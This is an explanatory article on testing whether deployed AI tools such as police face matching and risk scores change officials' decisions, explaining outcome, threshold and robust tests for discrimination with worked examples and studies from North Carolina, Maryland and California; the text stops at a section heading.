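# Measuring whether a deployed AI system changes real decisions, with outcome tests, threshold tests and difference-in-differences

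## Why a model's error rate does not show its effect on decisions

Police forces, courts and public agencies use computer models to help decide what happens to people. Some models compare a photograph of an unknown suspect with a database of custody photographs. Others estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, or pick out benefit claims for a second look. An officer, judge or caseworker usually makes the decision, using the model's result as one of several pieces of information.

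Developers and regulators mostly test such a model on a fixed set of cases with known answers. Its benchmark error is the share of those cases it gets wrong, overall or for each group of people. What happens to a person also depends on how many cases pass through the model and what officials do with its results.

Economists and statisticians have long tested whether police search, or judges detain, members of one racial group on weaker grounds than members of another. Their tests use records of decisions and outcomes and need no access to a model's inner workings, so they look useful for judging an AI system that an agency has already adopted. It is less clear whether the tests can estimate what the system changed, or can only describe the standard that officials apply once they have it.

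### From a model's output to a person's fate

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of British police face-matching software describes the steps between the model and an arrest. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a doorbell camera or social media, to the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody images. The software scores each stored face for similarity and returns a list of candidates. A trained operator compares the faces by eye. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it and is supposed to look for other evidence before acting. A decision, such as an arrest, comes only after this review. The outcome comes later, such as a conviction or the discovery that police have the wrong person.

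A November 2026 report by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, found that some investigators did not know that a facial recognition match is intelligence rather than evidence, and that some acted on a match without enough further enquiries. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) relays these findings from the Guardian's account. The Home Office, by contrast, maintains that nobody makes a decision solely on the basis of a match. Even when a person checks a match, they may be unable to catch the software's mistakes, because the software is often more accurate than people are and errs on the hard cases, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

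The cut-off, the similarity score a face must reach to appear on the list, matters as much. In autumn 2024 police chiefs kept the same software but raised the cut-off to reduce racial and other bias. They reversed the change a month later after forces complained of losing leads. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the stricter setting cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. At the Home Office's figure of about 25,000 searches a month, the number with a possible match would fall from about 14,000 to 3,500.

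A model can leave decisions unchanged whatever its error rate. In an invented example, several police forces use a model that flags drivers who may be carrying contraband. Of every 1,000 drivers officers stop, 100 carry contraband. Officers would search 100 of the 1,000 without the model, and they search the same people with it.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 drivers are carriers. At a loose cut-off, the model flags 180 drivers, 90 of them carriers. It misses 10 carriers and wrongly flags 90 other drivers, which makes 100 mistakes, an error rate of 10%. At a strict cut-off, it flags 40 drivers, 20 of them carriers. It misses 80 carriers and wrongly flags 20 other drivers, so the error rate is again 10%. Suppose also that without the model, officers would have searched 60 of the 180 drivers flagged at the loose cut-off and 30 of the 40 flagged at the strict one.

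| Force | Drivers stopped | Cut-off | Flagged | Flagged, but otherwise not searched | Do officers act on those flags? | Extra searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | loose | 180 | 120 | always | 120 |
| B | 1,000 | strict | 40 | 10 | always | 10 |
| C | 1,000 | loose | 180 | 120 | never | 0 |
| D | 50,000 | loose | 9,000 | 6,000 | always | 6,000 |

Officers in force C override the model whenever it recommends searching someone they would have let go, so a more accurate model would not change their decisions. A low error rate does not imply a small effect either. If a force's officers had been guessing whom to search, a model that never erred would change many of their searches.

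### Three questions, and the terms they need

A laboratory can measure a model's error rate on a test set with known answers before any agency has bought the product.

The people making decisions may apply different thresholds to different groups. A threshold is the estimated probability at which a decision-maker acts. An officer with a 20% threshold, for example, searches a driver when the chance of finding contraband seems to be at least 20%. Officers do not write this number down, and many could not state it, so researchers infer it from records of what officers did and found.

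The decision rate and the success rate can be calculated directly from those records. The decision rate is the share of a group that receives the decision, such as the share of stopped drivers whom officers search. The success rate is the share of decisions that turn out as intended, such as searches that find contraband. If officers search 100 of 1,000 drivers and find contraband on 30, the decision rate is 10% and the success rate is 30%. The outcome test is based on comparing success rates between groups. The records don't contain the risk distribution, which is how a group's members are spread over the probabilities that the decision-maker assigns them. Officers can apply the same threshold to two groups and still search them at different rates, because a larger share of one group is above the threshold.

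Did deployment change decisions? Answering this takes evidence about decisions made without the system, for instance from places that never adopted it, which is how difference-in-differences works. The definition is short. Let Dᵢ(1) equal 1 if person *i* receives the decision with the system in use, and 0 otherwise. Let Dᵢ(0) be the decision on the same person, in the same circumstances, without the system. Then

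deployment effect on person *i* = Dᵢ(1) − Dᵢ(0)

The effect is +1 for a driver whom officers search only because of the system, −1 for a driver who avoids a search because of it, and 0 for everyone else. No one can observe the decision about the same driver both with and without the system, so researchers estimate averages. A group's average effect is its decision rate with the system minus the rate it would have had without it. In force A, the decision rate goes from 10% to 22%, an effect of 12 percentage points.

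The average effect can understate how many decisions a system changes, because added and removed searches partly cancel out. If officers in force A stopped using their own judgement and searched only flagged drivers, they would search 180 people instead of 100, an average effect of 8 points. But the system would have changed 160 decisions, adding 120 searches and removing 40.

An evaluator who confuses unequal thresholds with an effect of deployment can miss a real effect or report one that doesn't exist. After adoption, officers in force D might apply a search threshold of exactly 20% to every group. A test for unequal thresholds would find no difference between groups, even though searches had more than doubled and the increase might have fallen mostly on one group. Another force might have searched one group on weaker grounds for years and continued to do so after buying the model. Its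 thresholds would be unequal even though deployment had no effect.

### When a changed decision is a harm

The measured effect of a deployment shows how much decisions changed and in which direction, but not whether the change was good or bad. An extra search may find a weapon. A face match may lead police to the wrong man, or it may identify a missing or dead person, a use the Home Office also lists. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work by Shelby in defining harm as "adverse lived experiences resulting from a system's deployment and operation in the world". It distinguishes harm from a hazard, which is a condition that could lead to harm, such as an uneven spread of outputs. A changed decision lies between a hazard and a harm, and showing that it led to harm requires two more pieces of information.

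The average effect of a system on decisions does not show who bears the change. Suppose 50 of the 120 extra searches in force A find contraband, and in the other 70 a driver who carried nothing waits at the roadside while an officer searches the car. If 60 of those 70 drivers belong to a minority that makes up a tenth of all drivers, the average for the whole force does not show that most of the fruitless searches fell on that minority. Face matching adds a complication, because a false match harms someone whose custody photograph happened to look similar, rather than the unknown person in the submitted picture.

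An evaluator also has to choose which outcome to count. Shaun Thompson, a London campaigner against knife crime, says that police detained him for 30 minutes after facial recognition cameras wrongly identified him, as Wilding and Boffey report. Police did not arrest him. The Federation of American Scientists describes two cases in the United States. Porcha Woodruff, eight months pregnant, spent 11 hours in detention after a bad match, and Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months behind bars. A study that counts wrongful arrests would include Woodruff and Gatlin equally and leave out Thompson. Counting hours of lost liberty would include all three and show how much their detentions differed. Neither measure would include what a victim gains when police find the right suspect sooner. The evaluator has to choose the outcome before looking at the data, and the choice is partly a judgement of value.

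### What published measures cover

Most published measures of AI systems assess the model or its output, not the decisions people make with it. Rismani and colleagues searched the computing literature for ways of measuring whether an AI system meets an ethical principle such as fairness or privacy, and extracted 791 measures from 257 articles. Of these, 57.3% assess the model and 42.6% its output, with some measures counted under both. Only 25.4% assess how users interact with the output. The focus on the model and output is stronger for fairness, the most studied principle, where 87.5% of measures assess the model or the output. Nearly all measures of trust concern the user, but a user's trust in a system does not show what the user decides.

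The review's main database search ended in August 2023 and covered computing venues, so it would have missed most field studies by economists and criminologists, who developed many of the methods for measuring decisions. The review is therefore good evidence of what AI researchers measure, but less so for research across all fields.

Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, reach a similar conclusion by argument rather than by counting. They compare benchmarks to clinical trials and argue that AI lacks an equivalent of epidemiology, the study of a treatment's effects once the population is using it. Their white paper promotes their own testing programme, in which large panels of remote participants would be observed using AI systems on set tasks. This would show how people use or ignore a model's output, but it would not provide observations of decisions such as an officer's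 choice whether to arrest someone.

### Official tests of face matching

Face matching has some of the most careful official benchmarks of any technology police use. *FRTE Demographics*, from the US federal standards agency NIST, summarises how error rates vary by age, sex and race in one-to-one matching, which checks a face against a single photograph. Searching a database is a different task with a different risk. Patrick Grother of NIST described a false positive in such a search as a wrong match on a list of candidates for further scrutiny.

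The best evidence on the software in the Police National Database is the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, photographed 401 volunteers, most from agencies for actors and extras and the rest police cadets. It searched for their faces among about 180,000 images, almost all real custody photographs. Some searches included the volunteer's own picture among those images. When it was absent, any candidate above the cut-off was a false positive.

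| Cut-off | True match found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At a cut-off of 0.80, the false-positive rate for Black volunteers was more than a hundred times the rate for white volunteers. Nearly all of the false positives among Black volunteers were for women, whose rate was 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men. At 0.70, the Black rate was only about four times the white rate, but the gap between them grew from 5 percentage points to 39. At 0.90, there were no false positives for any group, but the software found the true match for only 87% of Black volunteers, compared with 91% of white and 98% of Asian volunteers.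 Even a single model's benchmark error rate therefore depends on the cut-off, and the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which one is in use. The Home Office does say that the software finds the true match more than 99% of the time at the operational setting. In the laboratory's tests, it did so only at cut-offs of about 0.80 and below.

Newer software can do better. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) tested a live facial recognition system, which compares faces in a video stream with a watchlist. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no statistically significant differences between groups at two of three cut-offs, and gives no result for the third, which is the lowest.

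None of these figures is a rate of wrongful arrest. The laboratory's 2025 test did not cover the checks made by operators. Its pictures were mostly sharp, and the real database is about a hundred times larger than the test one, which makes a chance resemblance more likely. The rate of false candidates also depends on the mix of people police search for. With equal numbers of submitted faces from each group and a cut-off of 0.70, 34% of searches for someone not in the database returned a false candidate. Reweighting the faces to match police arrest figures reduced this to 13%. It also reduced Black women's share of the top-ranked false candidates from 37% to 9%, still well above their share of those arrests, which was about 1%.

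Records from actual use do not yet show how face-matching software changes police decisions. British police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them, about 215,000, returned at least one possible match. These figures come from an account of inspectors' findings in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-matching software. They do not show how many searches found the right person or how many led to an arrest. Wilding and Boffey found that, as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned by mistake. CaraComp adds that police do not always log their searches, which makes it hard to connect an arrest to the match behind it. Even complete logs would show only what investigators did with the software. To measure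 the deployment effect, a researcher also needs a comparison to estimate what the same investigators would have done with a grainy picture and no software.

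## Comparing the success rates of decisions between groups

Traffic searches are easier to study than face matches because police often record both the decision and its outcome. In North Carolina, officers note the race of each driver they stop, whether they searched and whether they found contraband. Researchers developed the tests for unequal thresholds using records like these and records of bank loans.

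The simplest test, the decision-rate test, compares how often each group receives the decision. About 80% of the drivers whom Maryland State Police searched on Interstate 95 between January 1995 and September 1996 were Black, though Black drivers made up 18% of motorists there. Knowles, Persico and Todd (1999), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, take these figures from a study for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and warn against reading them as proof of prejudice. Officers act on details that researchers rarely see. An Illinois State Police training manual, for example, lists tinted windows, attorneys' business cards and religious items meant to divert suspicion as signs of crime. If one group shows such signs more often, officers who ignore race will still search that group more. A test that leaves out these signs can mistake that difference for prejudice, an error called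 omitted-variable bias.

Comparing only people who have similar recorded characteristics reduces that problem but can hide real discrimination. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of Duke Power, which required a high-school diploma for promotion. The rule shut out many Black employees, and in 1971 the US Supreme Court found that it had little to do with job performance. Comparing only employees with the same schooling would have hidden the rule's effect on Black employees, because the rule excluded people based on their schooling.

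### Becker's argument about lending

In his *Nobel Lecture*, the economist Gary Becker (1993) argued that researchers studying discrimination in mortgage lending should find out whether banks earn more on their loans to minority borrowers than on their loans to white ones. A bank that discriminates will accept a barely profitable white applicant whom it would have turned down if he were Black. Becker called the wrong procedure the one used in earlier American studies, which compared white and minority applicants with similar incomes and credit histories and typically concluded that banks rejected too many Black applicants.

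Suppose a bank lends to white applicants who are at least 80% likely to repay, but requires Black applicants to be at least 90% likely. White borrowers with a chance between 80% and 90% lower the white repayment rate. The bank rejected all Black applicants in that range, so one would expect Black borrowers to repay more often. The researcher doesn't need to know what the loan officer saw in each file, because the officer already used that information to choose whom to lend to.

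Becker wanted to measure profit, including the interest charged. Later researchers usually count repayments, which is simpler but not quite the same. A bank that charged Black borrowers higher interest could earn more from them even if they repaid at the same rate as other borrowers.

### Running the test on police searches

An evaluator has to choose which decision to study and define who could have received it. Gaebler and Goel (2025) explain in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* that the test suits searches better than stops, because anyone an officer stops could be searched. The group who could be stopped is harder to define. It might be the residents of an area or the people present during the day, perhaps weighted by time spent outdoors, and nobody has good figures for most of these.

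Officers have little choice about some searches, such as those that carry out a warrant. Other searches depend on the driver's consent, and criminologists disagree about whether to count them. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) counts every type of search. Its main findings stay the same when it includes only searches based on probable cause, the legal standard for believing that a driver has contraband.

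The result can depend on how success is defined. The Maryland data are consistent with no prejudice against Black drivers if finding any amount of drugs counts as a success. Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001) note that this conclusion changes if police care only about large finds.

The rates are easy to calculate. Simoiu and colleagues calculated them for 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina from 2009 to 2014. They left out the State Patrol because it made 47% of the state's stops but only 12% of the searches, and so seemed to work differently.

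| Driver's race | Stops | Search rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.23 million | 3.1% | 32% |
| Black | 1.81 million | 5.4% | 29% |
| Hispanic | 0.38 million | 4.1% | 19% |
| Asian | 0.07 million | 1.7% | 26% |

A low success rate for searches suggests that officers search on weak grounds, because a search is a burden. For a benefit such as a loan, a high success rate suggests discrimination instead. The outcome test therefore indicates that North Carolina officers used a lower threshold for searching Black, Hispanic and Asian drivers than for searching white drivers. The decision-rate test points to the same conclusion for Black and Hispanic drivers, but not for Asian drivers, whom officers searched at the lowest rate. The two tests also gave different results for Black drivers in 42 of the 100 departments.

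### Why equal thresholds can produce unequal success rates

Becker's argument is about marginal cases, the applicants or drivers whom the decision-maker only just accepts or searches. The success rate is an average over everyone above the threshold, including people far above it. Write R for the probability that an officer assigns to a driver, and t for the officer's threshold. Then

decision rate = share of the group with R ≥ t

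success rate = average R among those with R ≥ t

A group's search rate and hit rate both depend on its risk distribution as well as on the search threshold t. This causes the problem of inframarginality, which Simoiu and colleagues illustrate with a hypothetical example. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers can easily tell which drivers are high-risk. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, whatever their race, so they find contraband on 75% of the white drivers they search and 50% of the Black drivers they search. The outcome test indicates discrimination against Black drivers even though officers apply the same threshold to both groups.

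In the same example, officers could raise the search threshold to 40% for Black drivers and lower it to 5% for white drivers without changing any searches, because no driver's risk lies between 1% and 50%. The success rates would remain 75% and 50%, so the test would still report discrimination against Black drivers even though the officers' standard favoured them.

The outcome test may have given the wrong answer in Raleigh, North Carolina. Police there searched 4% of the Black drivers they stopped and 2% of the white drivers. They found contraband in 16% of the searches of Black drivers and 13% of the searches of white drivers. Under the outcome test, the lower success rate for white drivers indicates discrimination against them. But stops of Black drivers were three times as likely as stops of white drivers to lead to a search based on the officer seeing something that looked like contraband.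 Across the whole dataset, searches of this kind succeed 52% of the time. A few of them can raise a group's average success rate even if officers also search many of its members on thin evidence. The threshold test, which estimates each group's search threshold and risk distribution together, suggests that officers in Raleigh applied a lower threshold to Black drivers.

Inframarginality matters more in some places than in others. An officer who searches more drivers would normally have to include less suspicious ones, so the success rate should fall. Feigenberg and Miller, in *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, compared highway patrol troopers in Texas and found no relation between how often they search and how often their searches find contraband. If an extra search is about as likely to succeed as the average one, the average success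 rate is a fair estimate of the marginal rate, and Becker's reasoning works reasonably well. An evaluator can't assume this elsewhere. Where officials receive cases more or less at random, researchers can sometimes estimate outcomes for marginal cases directly.

### A model in which the problem disappears

Knowles and colleagues defended the outcome test with a model of how police and drivers respond to each other. Drivers in the model decide whether to carry drugs based partly on how likely the police are to search people like them, whereas the example of drivers with a 1% or 75% chance of carrying drugs treats those chances as fixed.

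A driver who carries drugs gains u if police do not search the car and loses j if they do. If police search drivers of this type with probability γ, the average payoff from carrying is

(1 − γ)u − γj

Drivers are indifferent between carrying and not carrying when the expected payoff from carrying is zero. This happens when the probability of being searched is γ = u/(u + j), where u is the gain from a successful trip and j is the loss from getting caught. If the gain is 1 and the loss is 4, police have to search one driver in five to make drivers indifferent.

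Police gain from a search in proportion to P, the share of such drivers who are carrying drugs, and lose t on each search. If P were above t for drivers of old vans, police would search every old van, carrying drugs in one would never be worthwhile, and the drivers would stop. If P were below t, police would leave old vans alone, and everyone driving one would have a reason to carry drugs. The two sides settle only where P = t. The same holds for every visible type of driver, so all searches have the same chance of success, and the success rate equals the threshold t.

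In this model, search rates can also differ between groups without prejudice. If a group has more to gain from carrying drugs, or less to lose from a conviction, deterring it takes a higher search rate. Police then search that group more often, while the success rate stays at t. Prejudice here means only that police act as if searching one group were less of a burden, which makes t lower for that group.

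Knowles and colleagues tested this on 1,590 searches on Interstate 95 in Maryland between January 1995 and January 1999, which the state police recorded as part of a settlement with the ACLU. Black drivers made up 63% of those searched. They report that police found drugs in 34% of searches when the driver was Black, 32% when the driver was white and 11% when the driver was Hispanic. The difference between Black and white drivers could easily be due to chance. The Hispanic figure is based on only 97 searches, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance.

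Even if the model is right, the Maryland result does not show that police ignored race when deciding whom to search. Officers who search Black drivers more often because they think race predicts drug carrying will pass the test if their searches succeed equally often for each group. Knowles and colleagues call this statistical discrimination and distinguish it from prejudice, though both make an innocent Black driver more likely to be searched. Simoiu and colleagues note that American law bars officers from using race this way except in limited circumstances, such as when they have a specific description of a suspect.

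The model also requires drivers to be rational and to know how likely police are to search people like them, a requirement that the criminologists Engel and Tillyer have criticized, according to Simoiu and colleagues. Small changes to the assumptions can also change the conclusion. In *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches: Additional Theory and Evidence*, Dharmapala and Ross assume that police often never see a potential offender, and they distinguish serious offences from lesser ones. Under these assumptions, the same Maryland data are consistent both with prejudice against Black men and with no such prejudice. Engel (2008), in *Critique of the "Outcome Test" in Racial Profiling Research*, goes further and argues that researchers cannot tell from existing records why an officer searched someone, so they should not use the outcome test to identify racial profiling. She accepts that low success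 rates for searches of a minority can reveal a disparity.

The finding also depended on the road. *Reconsidering Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Sanga, 2009) reproduced it for Interstate 95, then added the state police's searches everywhere else in Maryland for the same years. Among all 5,306 searches, police found drugs on 35% of white drivers, 29% of Black drivers and 10% of Hispanic drivers. Sanga suggests that police may have changed their behaviour on Interstate 95 because the ACLU's lawsuit was about that road. Another possibility is that police search more intensively in areas with more minority drivers. When Sanga compared searches within the same neighbourhoods, using data up to 2006, the gap between Black and white drivers shrank from 9.8 to 7.7 percentage points, so location explained about a fifth of it.

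In 2006, Anwar and Fang proposed a different way around the problem, using the race of the officer. They rank groups of drivers by how often officers search them and by how often the searches succeed, separately for officers of each race. Suppose white officers search Black drivers more than white drivers, while Black officers do the opposite. The ranking then depends on the officer's race, which should not happen if no officer is prejudiced. Simoiu and colleagues point out that if officers of every race share the same bias, the rankings match and the test does not detect the bias. The test also requires the race of each officer, which many agencies do not record.

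### False positive rates have the same defect

Developers often compare a model's false positive rate between groups. For a model that recommends detention before trial, this rate is the share the model recommends detaining among people who would have complied with the terms of release. Like the success rate, it depends on the risk distribution, even though it looks like a more direct measure of fairness because it covers only people who would have complied.

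In *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, Grossman, Nyarko and Goel give an example with two groups of 100 defendants. Low-risk defendants have a 10% chance of violating the terms of release, and high-risk defendants have a 40% chance. A judge who can tell them apart perfectly releases all the low-risk defendants and detains all the high-risk ones.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
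|---|---|---|
| Low-risk defendants, released | 70 | 60 |
| High-risk defendants, detained | 30 | 40 |
| Defendants who would not violate | 81 | 78 |
| Of these, detained | 18 | 24 |
| False positive rate | 22% | 31% |

The judge treats defendants with the same risk the same way. The false positive rate is still 9 points higher in group 2, because more of its members are high-risk and 60% of high-risk defendants would not have violated the terms. To close the gap, the judge would have to detain some low-risk people in group 1 or release some high-risk people in group 2.

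Even a model that gave every defendant exactly the right probability would show the same gap once someone set a cut-off. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes this point about error rates in general and finds that false positive rates are particularly sensitive to a group's base rate, the share of its members who have the outcome. The philosophical paper *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) adds that equalising the rates would mean setting different thresholds for groups with different base rates, which overlooks people's interests as individuals.

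Some scholars disagree. Grossman and colleagues report that Arnold and co-authors use gaps in error rates as a direct measure of disparate impact, the legal term for a policy that puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage, intentionally or not. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman takes a middle view and treats a gap as a reason to investigate. Grossman and colleagues reply that courts already use differences in decision rates for that purpose, and that most people can see why a difference in detention rates might have an innocent explanation, while far fewer can see this for a difference in error rates. That argument is about what courts will understand, and it doesn't show that Hellman is wrong to treat the gap as a warning, particularly when the risk distributions reflect past policing.

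A gap in benchmark error does not by itself show unequal treatment, but it can have causes other than base rates. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of police face matching, false positives came only from searches for people who were not in the database, so the base rate was zero for every group and can't explain the much higher false positive rate for Black women. A given similarity score appears to be weaker evidence of a match for a Black woman than for a white woman. An operator who treats equal scores alike would then unintentionally accept weaker evidence against Black women.

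### Combining decision rates with success rates

The decision-rate test and the outcome test can each point in the wrong direction. Gaebler and Goel proved that, under one assumption about the risk distributions, they cannot both do so at once. Their robust outcome test reports discrimination against a group in police searches only if

1. officers search that group more often, and
2. those searches succeed less often.

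For loans, both conditions are reversed. The bank must lend to the group less often, and borrowers from the group must repay more often. If only one condition holds, the test is inconclusive. In the North Carolina figures, Black and Hispanic drivers meet both conditions and Asian drivers meet only the second.

The assumption, called the monotone likelihood ratio property, is that group B's share of stopped drivers either only rises or only falls as the risk of carrying contraband increases. For example, it holds if B makes up 20% of drivers with a 5% risk, 30% of those with a 20% risk and 45% of those with a 60% risk. It fails if the share rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

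When it holds, one group is riskier than the other in a strong sense. At any common threshold, a larger share of the riskier group lies above the threshold, and those people have a higher average risk than the people above it in the other group. The proof uses both facts. Suppose officers search group B more often than group A and find contraband less often, and suppose, contrary to the test's conclusion, that B's threshold is at least as high as A's.

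- If B is the less risky group, officers using a common threshold would search B no more often than A. Raising B's threshold can only reduce the searches of B. That contradicts the higher search rate.
- If B is the riskier group, searches of B at a common threshold would succeed at least as often as searches of A. Raising B's threshold can only increase B's success rate. That contradicts the lower success rate.

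B's threshold must therefore be lower than A's. The evaluator doesn't need to know which group is riskier or any details about individual drivers or officers. The test requires only two rates for each group, which many agencies already publish or could publish.

Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million stops made in 2022 by 56 California law enforcement agencies. It indicated discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and was inconclusive in nearly all the others. The ordinary outcome test suggested that officers in about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than they searched Black people. Gaebler and Goel doubt this result because it conflicts with many earlier studies of American policing. The conflict is a reason for suspicion, though some of those studies used the outcome test themselves.

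Grossman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about California using a different method. They used about 1.5 million stops from the same year to estimate each person's risk of carrying contraband, and found that officers searched Black and Hispanic people considerably more often than white people with comparable risk. The two studies share an author. They also use the same state records, so any flaw in those records would affect both.

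### When the robust test gives the wrong answer

The guarantee depends on the assumption, which can fail when drivers have a 1%, 50% or 75% chance of carrying contraband. Suppose 20% of Black drivers are at the 50% level, 10% of white drivers are at the 75% level, and everyone else is at 1%. With a common 10% threshold, officers search 20% of Black drivers and find contraband in 50% of those searches, and they search 10% of white drivers and find it in 75%. The robust test would indicate discrimination against Black drivers, because officers search them more often and those searches succeed less often, even though the threshold is the same for both groups. The assumption rules out this case because the Black share of drivers rises to 100% at the 50% level and then falls to zero at the 75% level.

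Smoother risk distributions can cause the same problem when officers find it much easier to judge risk in one group. Simoiu and colleagues constructed two hypothetical cases that an evaluator couldn't tell apart from their search and success rates. In both, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, with success rates of 39% and 44%. In one case the thresholds are 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue, so the robust test is right. In the other they are 30% and 25%, so the test is wrong because blue drivers face the lower threshold. Officers in the second case can more easily tell which blue drivers are innocent, so they search a smaller share of them and succeed more often, despite the lower threshold.

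Simoiu and colleagues thought such a situation quite ordinary. Innocent members of a minority who expect unfair treatment may look nervous, which makes them harder to tell apart from people who are carrying something. Nine years later, Gaebler and Goel (a co-author of the earlier paper) were more optimistic. They checked the assumption with data on loan defaults, reoffending by defendants, contraband found on pedestrians and law graduates' bar exam results. In each, the minority share rose or fell fairly steadily with risk, with some departures. They then used these risk distributions to simulate decisions with many pairs of thresholds. When the robust test gave a result, it almost always identified the correct direction of discrimination, while the ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group that the decision-makers had favoured.

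This is encouraging, but the check is incomplete because Gaebler and Goel estimated risk from recorded information, and an officer at the roadside sees more than that. If a driver's manner tells officers more about one group than another, the recorded data might satisfy the assumption while the officers' own estimates do not. Gaebler and Goel could not check the assumption directly for the California stops, because officers recorded many details only when they made a search. Instead, the researchers relied on the resemblance between the California data and the pedestrian data, which came from another police force. A new AI tool could also break the assumption by making risk easier to judge in one group than in another.

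The test also detects only severe discrimination when base rates differ greatly, as they do for the bar exam, so an inconclusive result is not evidence of equal treatment. It shows which group's threshold is higher, but not by how much. It also depends on success being recorded without bias, an assumption that is reasonable for contraband but less so for outcomes that officials judge for themselves.

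Discrimination in this test means only that groups face different thresholds when measured against true risk. A bank might apply one cut-off to everyone but use a model that underestimates how often one group repays. That group would then have to meet a higher standard, which the test would count as discrimination even though nobody intended it. This helps in auditing an AI system because an evaluator can detect the unequal standard without inspecting the model. But the test cannot show whether the model created that standard, since loan officers may have been just as strict with the group before the bank used the model.

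### An early audit of a health score

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found an unequal standard of this sort in a commercial algorithm that American health systems were already using. The algorithm scored patients to identify those with complex needs, so that health systems could offer them extra help. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

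Obermeyer and colleagues' comparison works like an outcome test for a benefit, assuming that extra help should go to the sickest patients. A Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to reach the same score, much as Becker's Black borrower had to be more likely to repay to get the same loan. The comparison also avoids inframarginality because it looks at patients with equal scores, so patients far above the cut-off could not raise any group's average.

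The bias arose because the algorithm predicted future health care costs and treated them as a measure of illness. Black patients have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on other patients who are equally ill. A benchmark that scored predictions against actual costs could have missed the bias entirely. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted both cost and health, which reduced the bias by more than four-fifths on one measure.

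Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The calculation compares the existing score with a corrected one, so it shows how much the choice of score could matter in a programme that follows the score closely. However, doctors and administrators may override a score, and some may do so more for one group than another. The calculation also does not measure the effect of deployment, which depends on whom the same health systems would have chosen without the algorithm. Doctors relying on their own impressions or on past spending might have chosen fewer or more Black patients than were chosen using the biased score.

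## Estimating the threshold at which decisions are made

The threshold test is meant to estimate the standard that officers apply to doubtful cases, which an average success rate can hide. Simoiu and colleagues, who devised it, start with a simple model of how a search happens, then work out which thresholds and risk distributions would produce the searches and finds in police records.

The test needs three counts for each racial group in each police department: how many drivers officers stopped, how many they searched, and how many searches found contraband. As with the outcome test, the evaluator doesn't need to know what made an officer suspicious. For each driver, the model uses a single number to represent the officer's overall estimate of the risk that the driver is carrying contraband.

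### From risk to search to contraband

The model takes each stop through three steps.

1. The officer weighs everything visible and arrives at a probability p that the driver is carrying contraband. Across the stopped drivers of one group in one department, these probabilities follow a beta distribution.
2. The officer searches if p is at least t, the threshold for that group in that department.
3. A search finds contraband with probability p.

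The third step assumes that officers' estimates are accurate, so that a fifth of the drivers they assign a 20% risk are carrying contraband. If officers searched one group at what they believed was a 20% risk, but the true risk was 10%, the test would estimate their threshold for that group at about 10%.

A beta distribution is a curve over the numbers between 0 and 1, and two quantities fix its shape. The first, φ, is the average, which here is the share of stopped drivers who carry contraband. The second, λ, controls how closely the risks bunch around that average. When λ is high, most drivers look about equally risky to officers. When it is low, officers can pick out many drivers as clearly safe or clearly suspicious. Let S(t; φ, λ) be the share of the curve above t. Then

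search rate = S(t; φ, λ)

success rate = φ × S(t; φ′, λ + 1) ÷ S(t; φ, λ), where φ′ = (φλ + 1) ÷ (λ + 1)

The numerator of the second formula is the share of all stopped drivers who carry contraband and have a p above the threshold. It equals the share who carry, φ, times the proportion of carriers above the threshold. Among carriers, p also follows a beta distribution, but with a higher average, φ′, because drivers with a high p are more likely to be carriers.

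In a hypothetical police department, the average risk that a stopped driver is carrying contraband (φ) is 10%, and λ, which sets how closely drivers' risks cluster around that average, is 10. Officers search drivers whose risk is above 20%, who make up 13.4% of all stopped drivers and 37.6% of carriers. Out of 1,000 stopped drivers, 100 of them carriers, officers search 134 and find contraband on about 38, a success rate of 28%, and the other 62 carriers are not searched. The success rate is 8 points higher than the threshold because it averages over everyone searched, including drivers whose risk is well above 20%. This is the problem of inframarginality.

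### Three unknowns and two rates

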